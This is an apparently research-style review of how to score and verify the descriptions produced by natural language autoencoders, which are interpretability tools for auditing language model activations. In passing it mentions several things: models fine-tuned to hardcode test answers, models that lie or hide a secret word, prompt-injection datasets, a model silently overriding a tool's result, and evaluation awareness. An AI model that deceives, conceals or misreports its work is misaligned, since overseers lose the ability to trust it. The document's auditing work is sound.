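Giving the reconstructor the original prompt instead of the description doesn't solve this problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tried this with the Qwen2.5-7B NLA on web text. On a rescaled cosine where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect reconstruction, descriptions scored 0.84 and the original text scored 0.27. The reconstructor was trained on descriptions, so removing words from a prompt and feeding it the rest would be weak evidence of how the original model used them.

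The score above measures how much worse the reconstruction gets, not how much it changes. Suppose the rebuilt vector is 20 degrees to one side of h with a word and 20 degrees to the other side without it. The error is 0.12 in both cases, so the word scores 0, although removing it moved the rebuilt vector by 40 degrees, a squared distance of 0.47. Comparing the two rebuilt vectors with each other is a better way to find out what the reconstructor responds to.

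Some informative words can't earn a score at all. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the training objective discards the length of the activation, so words about its length can't reduce the error. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a less obvious gap. Many activations may fit the same description. If their average is μ, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with a vector of length 1 is

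2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" leaves only left and right, but these still average to zero, so the best possible error stays at 2. An occlusion map would therefore give "horizontal" a score of 0, even though the word rules out half the possibilities.

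In newer designs, word scores may reflect less of what a description contains. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the read position, but their reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. A word that correctly describes something found only in layer 12 could therefore score zero.

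### Truncation: rebuilding from the first few lines

When a description grows from the front, the read position is always the last token of the fixed prompt around it, so no gap opens in the text. The gain from line k is

gain(k) = FVE(first k lines) − FVE(first k − 1 lines)

For a single activation, FVE is measured relative to the average error of the constant guess, so it can fall below zero when a short prefix makes the reconstructor's error larger than that average.

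*NLA v3*, an online demonstration for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, draws this curve for any token the user clicks. Its verbalizer writes several lines, and bars show the FVE for the first line, then for the first two lines together, and so on.

Training does not reward an ordinary verbalizer for putting the most important content first. *NLA v3* adds this incentive by cutting descriptions during training at a random length, drawn uniformly from 1 to 120 tokens. Presumably the reconstructor receives only the tokens before the cut. Token p then survives with probability (121 − p)/120, which is 1 for the first token, one half for the 61st and less than 1 percent for the 120th. If a fact would reduce the error equally at the first token and the 61st, it adds twice as much reward, on average, at the first. *NLA ordered-features*, a related model for Qwen3-8B, applies the same idea to whole features.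 Its verbalizer lists about ten, and training cuts the list after a random number of them.

The demonstration also lets users run a test with a known answer by adding a direction for sycophancy, neuroticism or the colour yellow to the activation before the verbalizer describes it. The trait typically enters the list when the added vector is about 0.3 times as long as the activation, and it reaches the first line by the time the two are equally long. For these directions, at least, the order of the lines reflects how strongly the activation contains the trait. The curve still has the usual limitation of growing the description from the front, which is that a line repeating an earlier one adds nothing.

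### Occlusion: removing one word

A public dataset contains the results of truncating and occluding descriptions from an NLA for Llama 3.3 70B. The activations come from versions of that model fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases. The descriptions are 61 to 117 words long. The dataset has no card, so the meanings of its columns are partly inferred from their names and values. For example, the error column equals twice the cosine distance, which suggests that it is the squared distance between vectors of length 1. The table below shows five of the first ten rows.

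| Token described | Error with full description | Change when the first word is removed | Error with the first word alone | Error with the "minimal words" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Complete" | 0.162 | +0.0002 | 1.480 | 0.175 |
| "purpose" | 0.249 | −0.0064 | 1.340 | 0.270 |
| "is" | 0.432 | −0.0051 | 1.460 | 0.472 |
| "assistant" | 0.894 | −0.0006 | 1.788 | 0.981 |
| A marker that ends a turn | 1.159 | −0.0116 | 1.261 | 1.245 |

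The description of "Complete" begins "Technical chat prompt-response format". Removing "Technical" raises the error by only 0.0002, so the word seems to add little. In the same row, "Technical" alone has an error of 1.480, nine times that of the full description.

Both numbers are correct because they come from different comparisons. Removing "Technical" still leaves the reconstructor with "chat", "prompt-response" and dozens of other words that suggest the same kind of text. When the reconstructor receives only "Technical", it has almost no information about the activation, so the error of 1.480 mostly reflects the absence of the other words.

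Reconstruction from a one-word description is also worse than the constant guess, whose average error can't exceed 1. A likely reason is that the rebuilt vector always has length 1, however little information the reconstructor has. The constant guess is a shorter vector, so it produces a smaller error when it points the wrong way. A one-word description is also unlike anything the reconstructor was trained on.

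Neither number shows whether "Technical" carries any information. Finding out would take one more run, on an empty description. If the error there were 1.9, "Technical" would have reduced it by about 0.4, and its low occlusion score would suggest that other words in the description carry the same information. If the error were also 1.48, the word would have no effect in either test. The dataset leaves the truncation score of every first word blank, presumably because nobody ran the empty description.

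The truncation scores for this description, from the second word to the last, must add up to 1.480 − 0.162 = 1.318, because the last prefix is the full text. They average between 0.011 and 0.022 per word, depending on the description's length. Removing the second word, "chat", from the full text raises the error by only 0.0023. A score of 0.0002 may be only rounding error, so anyone using such a map should first measure its noise floor.

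In six of the first ten rows, removing the first word improved the reconstruction. In the description of "is", removing the second word, "text", lowered the error by 0.0127. A negative score means that including the word moves the rebuilt vector further from the true activation. The word isn't necessarily false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims one at a time, they found only a noisy tendency for true claims to matter more than false ones.

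### The "minimal words"

The dataset also lists a reduced set of 1 to 112 words for each description, along with the error when the reconstructor gets only those words. In nine of the first ten rows, the reduced set's error is 6 to 10 percent higher than the full description's, and in the tenth it is slightly lower. The procedure therefore seems to discard words as long as the error stays within 10 percent of the original. This rule is inferred from those ten rows and is not documented.

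Under such a rule, a poor reconstruction makes it easy to discard almost everything. For "Complete", the error can rise by no more than 0.016, and the reduced set keeps many words, including "a", "the" and "then". For the marker that ends a turn, the error starts at 1.159 and can rise by up to 0.116, and the whole set shrinks to "fragment", which gives an error of 1.245.

The word "Fragment" does not summarise that activation. The description's first "word" is a stray formatting tag, which alone gives an error of 1.261, also within 10 percent of the original. Because the full description hardly does better than this empty tag, almost any single word would come within 10 percent.

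The row for "assistant" also keeps just one item, an invented email address that begins with "assistant". Here, though, the address alone gives an error of 0.981, while "Structured", the first word of the description, alone gives 1.788. The address therefore does carry some information, probably the token itself. A one-word set can mean either that one word accounts for most of the description's effect or that no word does, and comparing its error with that of an arbitrary word distinguishes the two.

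The reduced sets may not be the smallest possible. If the procedure discards words one at a time, the result depends on the order, because removing one of two redundant words makes the other necessary.

### Removing paragraphs and sentences

Removing longer parts of a description avoids broken grammar and removes more of the repetition. One experiment tested this on the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, using descriptions of 20,000 random tokens from general text and 20,000 from chats. Nearly all the descriptions the experimenter read had the same three-paragraph structure. The first paragraph names the kind of document, the second quotes and explains the surrounding text, and the third describes the current token. Removing the first two together raised the error only a little, while removing the third raised it much more.

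The position of the important paragraph probably comes from the NLA's first training stage. The prompt that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude for the summaries asks for the most important features first, but requires the last feature to describe the end of the text. The activation comes from the text's last token, so a paragraph about the end of the text is useful to the reconstructor. In the word-removal data for Llama, later words also seemed to contribute more.

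*NLA Thought Anchors* reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B, with the first sentence mattering most. The experiment used activations from the model's answers to school mathematics problems, taken either at the marker before the final answer or at the answer itself. The first sentence had the largest effect on both the reconstruction error and whether the description contained the answer.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
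|---|---|---|
| Activations | Random tokens from general text and chats | Tokens at or just before an answer in mathematics |
| Unit | Paragraphs, with the first two removed together | Single sentences |
| Method | Deletion | 40 rollouts per sentence |
| Readout | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error, and whether the description contains the answer |
| Most important part | Last | First |

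The rollouts may explain much of the difference. The write-up doesn't define them, but a rollout usually means that a model rewrites the sentence and then continues from there. If the verbalizer did this, changing a sentence also changed every sentence after it. The measured effect of the first sentence would then include its influence on the rest of the description. Measuring by deletion excludes this influence because the other paragraphs stay the same.

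The results also depended on whether Qwen answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, the last sentence mattered most for whether the description contained Qwen's own answer, and the reconstruction error was about 30 percent higher. Deleting every mention of the final answer raised the error more when Qwen was correct than when it was wrong at the marker before the answer, but not at the answer itself. Which part of a description matters therefore depends on the token as well as the NLA.

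### Corruption: rewording and shuffling

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote whole descriptions to test whether the verbalizer was encoding information in its wording that only the reconstructor could decode. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but these changes also discard information.

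Dingeto ran similar tests on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, with the rescaled cosine as the score.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 | 4% |

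The reconstructor depends mostly on meaning, since a paraphrase changes many words but keeps nearly all of the score. Shuffling individual words lowers the score far more than shuffling bullet points did in the Claude NLAs. Word shuffling keeps every word but disrupts the relations between them, such as who did what to whom, so a list of separate word scores can't represent the loss.

Masking all the content words destroys the reconstruction, but changing a single fact usually has little effect. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims by replacing each with a false alternative, such as a different name. Only 2.1 percent of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. The test has low sensitivity, so the true share of claims that affect the reconstruction is probably higher.

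These replacements also show that a corruption test can easily go wrong if the edits change more than intended. A language model wrote the edits, and each was supposed to change only one claim. The first model Dingeto tried did this in only 68.4 percent of cases, mostly because it also rewrote some of the surrounding text. The extra changes made claims look about seven times as important as they were. A different model got 99.3 percent of its edits right.

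Using those valid edits, Dingeto also compared corruption with occlusion by masking the words of each claim with a neutral filler. The two methods agreed almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997, which means that if one claim mattered when replaced and another did not, masking gave the first a higher score 99.7 percent of the time. Masking takes less work and is apparently good enough to find which single claims in a description matter, even though the two methods often disagree on prompts.

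The agreement may not extend to larger replacements. In the Gemma experiment, replacing a paragraph with one from an unrelated description consistently did more damage than removing it, probably because the unrelated paragraph added details of some other activation.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can also edit a description to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the carrot couplet, using the description that suggested a rhyme with "rabbit".

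1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. They rebuilt one vector from the original description and one from the edited description, and took the difference Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).
3. They added Δ to Claude Opus 4.6's real activation at the line break, scaled by a strength α, and let the model continue:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

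At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme. The most common endings became "mouse", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and "house", which appeared about equally often. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines ended with odd remarks.

Using the difference avoids most of the reconstruction's flaws, because any error the two rebuilt vectors share cancels out and the original activation keeps everything the description left out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead replaced the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. But the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

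The experiment shows that the edited words correspond to something the model uses, which a reconstruction score cannot show. But it changed many words at once, so it doesn't rank them by importance. The difference vector, Δ, could also serve as a direction for an attribution map of the prompt. To test whether "carrot" in the prompt contributed to the plan that the description mentions, a researcher could change the word, run Claude again and measure how far the activation moved along Δ.

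Since the edited description contained "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment reduces this worry. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of the activation at a token in that system prompt and added the resulting difference vector at the same token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, although the edit did not ask for odd numbers. The setting is fragile, and the effect doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

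Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then influence the choice, but it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards one answer just as well as a belief. I find the weaker reading safer because the experiment would have had the same result whichever of these the activation represented.

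### Choosing which activations to describe

Mapping one description takes about a hundred runs of the reconstructor, and a transcript contains hundreds or thousands of activations that a researcher could describe. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose among them. Its method selects token positions in the transcript before the verbalizer writes anything, and doesn't score the words of a description.

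They had the verbalizers of four open models describe every token of every transcript, 4.7 million descriptions in all. Two of their datasets contain prompt injections, instructions planted to hijack the model. The other two contain transcripts of models that lie or conceal a secret word. Another language model judged whether each description was about the threat. In one of the injection datasets, descriptions of tokens inside the planted instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to mention the attack as descriptions of tokens outside it.

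Torrielli and colleagues then tried to predict these judgements from thirteen signals that a single run of the model provides. Four are based on the model's predictions, such as how surprising the token was, four on attention, and five on the activations, such as how much they change from one token to the next. The team also tested 234 mixtures of two signals. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, the best single signal came from the activations.

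A simpler method ranked positions better than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. It uses only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message, the reply or the markers between them, and how far into the transcript the token comes. It therefore chooses positions without running the model.

The table shows the success rate from describing 5 percent of the positions, as a percentage of the success rate from describing all of them. An attempt succeeds if it produces at least one relevant description.

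| Dataset | Chat structure | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection (planted instructions) | 99.5 | 76.1 |
| Tensor Trust (attempts to hijack a model) | 100 | 100 |
| Models concealing a secret word | 95.8 | 59.4 |

The Tensor Trust result is not evidence about the method, since most positions in that dataset give a relevant description anyway. On a fourth dataset, Liars' Bench, chat structure reached 81.3 percent because the evidence of lying is spread over the conversation. Requiring three relevant descriptions instead of one, which gives some protection against invented details, lowered the figures to 78.5 percent for OpenPromptInjection and 56.8 percent for the secret words.

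The structural method learned from transcripts that already had judgements, and in each dataset the threat tends to appear in the same part of the conversation. To use the method on a new kind of transcript, an auditor would first have to describe and judge a sample of positions throughout the text.

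## Whether the words that matter are true

A researcher could use a map of a description to separate its facts from its inventions if two assumptions held. The first is that if removing a word such as "rabbit" makes the reconstruction worse, the word is true of the activation. The second is that if removing a word doesn't change the reconstruction, the word is noise.

Dingeto separates whether a claim is true from whether it affects the reconstruction score, and calls a claim grounded if changing it alone lowers that score by more than a set threshold. A claim can therefore be true and grounded, true but not grounded, false but grounded, or neither true nor grounded.

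| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | As the inference predicts | The reconstructor uses the wording although the statement is wrong |
| **Not grounded** | The reconstructor doesn't need the fact or can't use it | As the inference predicts |

Denamganaï distinguishes claims whose truth depends on the text (such as "the user asks about trademarks"), claims whose truth depends on the activation, and claims about what the model is doing, such as planning a rhyme. Nearly all the evidence concerns claims about the text, because anyone can check them by reading it. Even these claims are an imperfect guide to the activation, which need not contain every detail of the text before it.

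### Removing true and false claims

The best evidence for the inference comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text resembling the model's training data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that the text could confirm or refute and judged each one. The researchers then deleted each claim in turn and measured the rise in reconstruction error. On average, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones and, among false claims, more for those related to the text. Both trends were noisy within single transcripts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. Haiku 4.5 also misjudged some claims, which may account for part of the noise.

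More specific claims were true less often. The text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention.

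Because so many claims are false, most of the claims that matter can be false even if true claims matter more on average. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 claims are true, and that deletion does serious harm for 20 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. Then 50 true claims and 75 false ones matter, so 60 percent of the claims that matter are false.

If false claims helped reconstruction less than true ones, training should make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that it rose. Their index combines the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support with the number of writing defects. Its correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B. These results show that better reconstruction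 doesn't prevent false claims, but they don't show that it causes them, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

The descriptions became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues had another model answer questions about a text using only a description of the text, and then using only the description of a similar text with a different answer. At the start of reinforcement learning, the correct answer was typically 2 to 3 times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred updates, it was 3 to 11 times as probable, depending on the model.

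False sentences can carry useful information. One source text says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they convey that the text gives someone's real name, and "Ellzell" resembles the end of "Grizzell". An occlusion map could reasonably give "Ellzell" a high score.

### Starting from false descriptions

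Claude normally writes the summaries that start an NLA's training. In one experiment, it instead had to write statements that were related to each text but entirely untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop in Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The experimenters trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B starting from the false summaries and another starting from normal ones, then had Claude judge each NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts.

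| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible than they were at the start. The model was small and the training data limited, and better NLAs are more accurate. But the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims with an FVE of only 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't show which of two NLAs is more accurate either.

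The experimenters proposed two causes. The first is that the false summaries were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, such as the final word "wheat" in the workshop advertisement, and the activation comes from that last token. In a side experiment with a shorter run, they trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The last paragraph is evidently enough for most of the score, but it also contains guesses about what comes next, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the quotation.

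The other proposed cause is that the false claims varied systematically with the text. If Claude tended to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and shipping routes for texts about trade, the reconstructor could learn that "fishing villages" indicates a text about crafts. Removing the phrase would then make the reconstruction worse, even though the phrase is false.

In a different run, the experimenters ended every summary with the same sentence, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 updates, probably because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens and the sentence took up space without helping. This supports a weaker form of the inference, in which words that survive training tend to carry information, though not necessarily by being true.

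Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would take every cat for a dog. The occlusion map would not reveal the swap either, because "dog" would get the score that "cat" had before. So no score that comes from the reconstructor alone can show that words have their ordinary meaning.

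### Private codes and missing facts

Real NLAs start from English summaries, so a wholesale exchange of meanings is unlikely, but smaller exchanges do occur. Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template, so the true content of each was known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but in the description she is at a market with a mirror.

| Word in the description | True? | Drop in score when changed |
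|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |

The two false words matter a good deal here and the true word barely matters, so whether a word matters doesn't show whether it is true. All five runs with standard training developed such codes.

Replacing the reconstructor can expose coded claims. When the replacement had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. A researcher with a second reconstructor can make the same comparison for a word map, and should distrust any word whose score disappears. Denamganaï compared reconstructors this way on two released NLAs and found signs of a private code in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

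The Qwen NLA has a different problem, because few of its specific claims affect the reconstruction at all. In Dingeto's audit, 1.6 to 4.2 percent of them counted as grounded, depending on the threshold. In a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Dividing the middle estimate of 2.1 percent by that rate, to account for missed claims, still gives less than 8 percent, although a control with topics is only a rough guide to how well the test detects specific facts.

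Much of the missing detail seems to be absent from the activation itself. After correction for chance, a probe recovered specific facts about 6 percent of the time and the general topic about 18 percent. The verbalizer apparently fills the gaps with invented details. These details have no effect and are noise, so the second half of the inference holds for them.

### A sentence and its negation

A claim can also have no effect when the fact is present. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked a Qwen model and a Gemma model each question twice, once plainly and once after a user had stated an opinion, and compared the answers to see whether the opinion had changed them. The released NLAs then described the activation at the end of the prompt that included the opinion.

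Sood reconstructed each of 200 descriptions per model in four versions:

- unchanged
- with an added sentence correctly stating whether the opinion had moved the model
- with the opposite sentence
- with an unrelated sentence of similar length

The true sentence helped no more than its negation, and both gave a worse reconstruction than the unrelated sentence. The true and false sentences share most of their words, so a reconstructor that responds mainly to topic would treat them almost alike. Neither resembles what a verbalizer normally writes, which may partly explain the worse reconstruction.

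The activations contained information about whether the opinion had worked, since probes predicted it better than classifiers that used the descriptions. This was clearest in a related experiment, in which the prompt claimed that most people had chosen a certain answer. A probe on Qwen's activations had an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.577 for a classifier that used the descriptions and 0.5 for chance. A probe limited to one dimension still reached 0.765.

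Sood suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this fact. The one-dimensional probe suggests why, since a fact that occupies one direction among thousands can hardly affect the reconstruction error. A word with a score near zero may still describe what an auditor wants to know.

### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from the criterion. To rebuild an activation, a description has to distinguish it from other activations, but it can do that without explaining what the activation does.

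Their example is a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. A researcher could delete the second claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstructed vector. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a lineup without knowing what he did.

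They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers had identified internal features that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The experiment tested a prediction that would have failed if the features had stood for something else, which reconstruction doesn't do.

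Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the claim-removal results. True claims about a text usually lie closest to the activation, related false claims further away, and unrelated claims furthest. Closeness alone would therefore produce the order that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment did not test claims that the model is planning, hiding or deciding something.

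This reading fits the false-start experiment well, but a word map can still be useful. Where true claims tend to be closest, a high score is weak evidence of truth. Changing a claim about what the model is doing can also move the rebuilt vector, as changing "rewarded" to "penalized" did. Šekrst and Geld accept this and propose a test based on it. The researcher edits the claim and rebuilds the vector. If the vector stays the same, the claim counts as unverified. If it moves, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

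Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying and describing on about 95 real conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several versions with one or two details changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark". Denamganaï then tested how well other models and scoring methods could pick out the true account using the NLA's description. A gain of 0 percent means the description helped no more than a description of something else, and 100 percent means a perfect ranking.

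| Task and evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| Find which conversation an account describes, from Qwen's NLA | 58 to 74% |
| Tell the true account from its rivals, language model reading Qwen's description | 12% |
| The same, with Gemma's description | about 25% |
| The same, with the conversation itself | 92 to 100% |

The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but kept few of the details that separated a true account from a slightly false one. A word map would need those same details to distinguish true words from false ones.

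### Training for truth

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B trained with an added fact-checking reward. This made its descriptions more truthful while keeping the information needed for reconstruction. The reward is based only on exact matches with the text, so it can't be used to check paraphrases or claims about the model's reasoning.

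Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. This can reward a description for ruling out some possibilities even if the average of the rest stays the same, as with "horizontal" in their example of four directions. Compared with their own standard NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus, and was about as useful overall. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, which isn't surprising, because the new task doesn't reward truth either.

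Dingeto trains the model under study. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the model's activations during training:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w sets how strongly training favours activations from which the facts are easy to read. In the template stories, new NLAs then output the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

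The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 chosen words. About 45 percent of the words the verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A separate probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. It distinguished the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, up from 0.823.

Dingeto also tried to game the reconstruction score by replacing a true word with whichever false word kept the score highest. These replacements lowered the score by 0.022, compared with 0.173 for a random false word. The probe still detected them with an AUC of 0.952 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model. A claim's effect on reconstruction is therefore a poor safeguard against deliberate falsehood.

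RECAP has to be part of the model's training, and it protects only the chosen content. The benefit mostly disappears within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. RECAP also shows only that the activation stores a fact. In Dingeto's tests, overwriting the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

### Does the description reveal more than the text?

A claim can be true and matter to the reconstruction without revealing anything new about the model. If an activation encodes the name "Alice" and the verbalizer adds a guess at her nationality, that guess may be right even though the model under study never represented her nationality.

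Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) with two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both insert activations into a second model and ask it a question, and neither trains on reconstruction. The researchers compared them with a model that was given only the original text. Average accuracy on questions such as which currency a country uses was as follows.

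| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted knowledge from the other model. To test that directly, Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, whose details the verbalizers couldn't have learned in their own training. Both verbalizers scored zero. They scored zero again in a follow-up with fewer possible answers, even though a probe found the right one 25 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance, so the activations held some of the information.

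*Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about activations, partly answers this. Models trained on such biographies answered more than 80 percent of open questions correctly but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance. The models may therefore never have represented the knowledge firmly. The oracles also got better at open questions with more training data, so the zeros don't show a limit on all verbalizers.

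An experiment on mathematics problems comes closer to testing NLAs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone, without any activation. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten matched it. Although choosing the best of ten favors the imitations, a low reconstruction error on such problems can't show that the NLA has captured the model's reasoning.

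### What the defenders reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for themes rather than trusting single claims, and they give more weight to a claim that recurs at several positions. To test this, they described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim about the final token. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Recurrence provides evidence that a word map of one description lacks, but the ten descriptions are not independent. The same verbalizer writes them all, and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so it could repeat a mistake.

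They also respond by confirming important findings with other methods. In one case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output, showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active at the original problem and that the model attended more to its own answer than to the tool's.

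In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with answers in the original language.

These cases show that a description full of false details can still lead to a correct explanation. But they were selected, so they don't show how often a convincing theme fails to lead to one.

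Šekrst and Geld object that descriptions are hardest to confirm where auditors most need to confirm them. To test whether descriptions detect a model's belief that it is being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use, made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from that belief. The descriptions changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld say this shows that something in the activations tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but that it could reflect the artificial style of the prompts rather than the belief. For a hidden goal in a deployed model, there may be no known answer to check the description against.

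One proposal is for auditors to measure the error rate on claims they can check and treat it as a minimum for claims they can't. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of claims. Some of those claims may be true, since a statement about the model can be correct without support in the text. An auditor would still need separate evidence before believing any one of them, even if removing it makes the reconstruction much worse.
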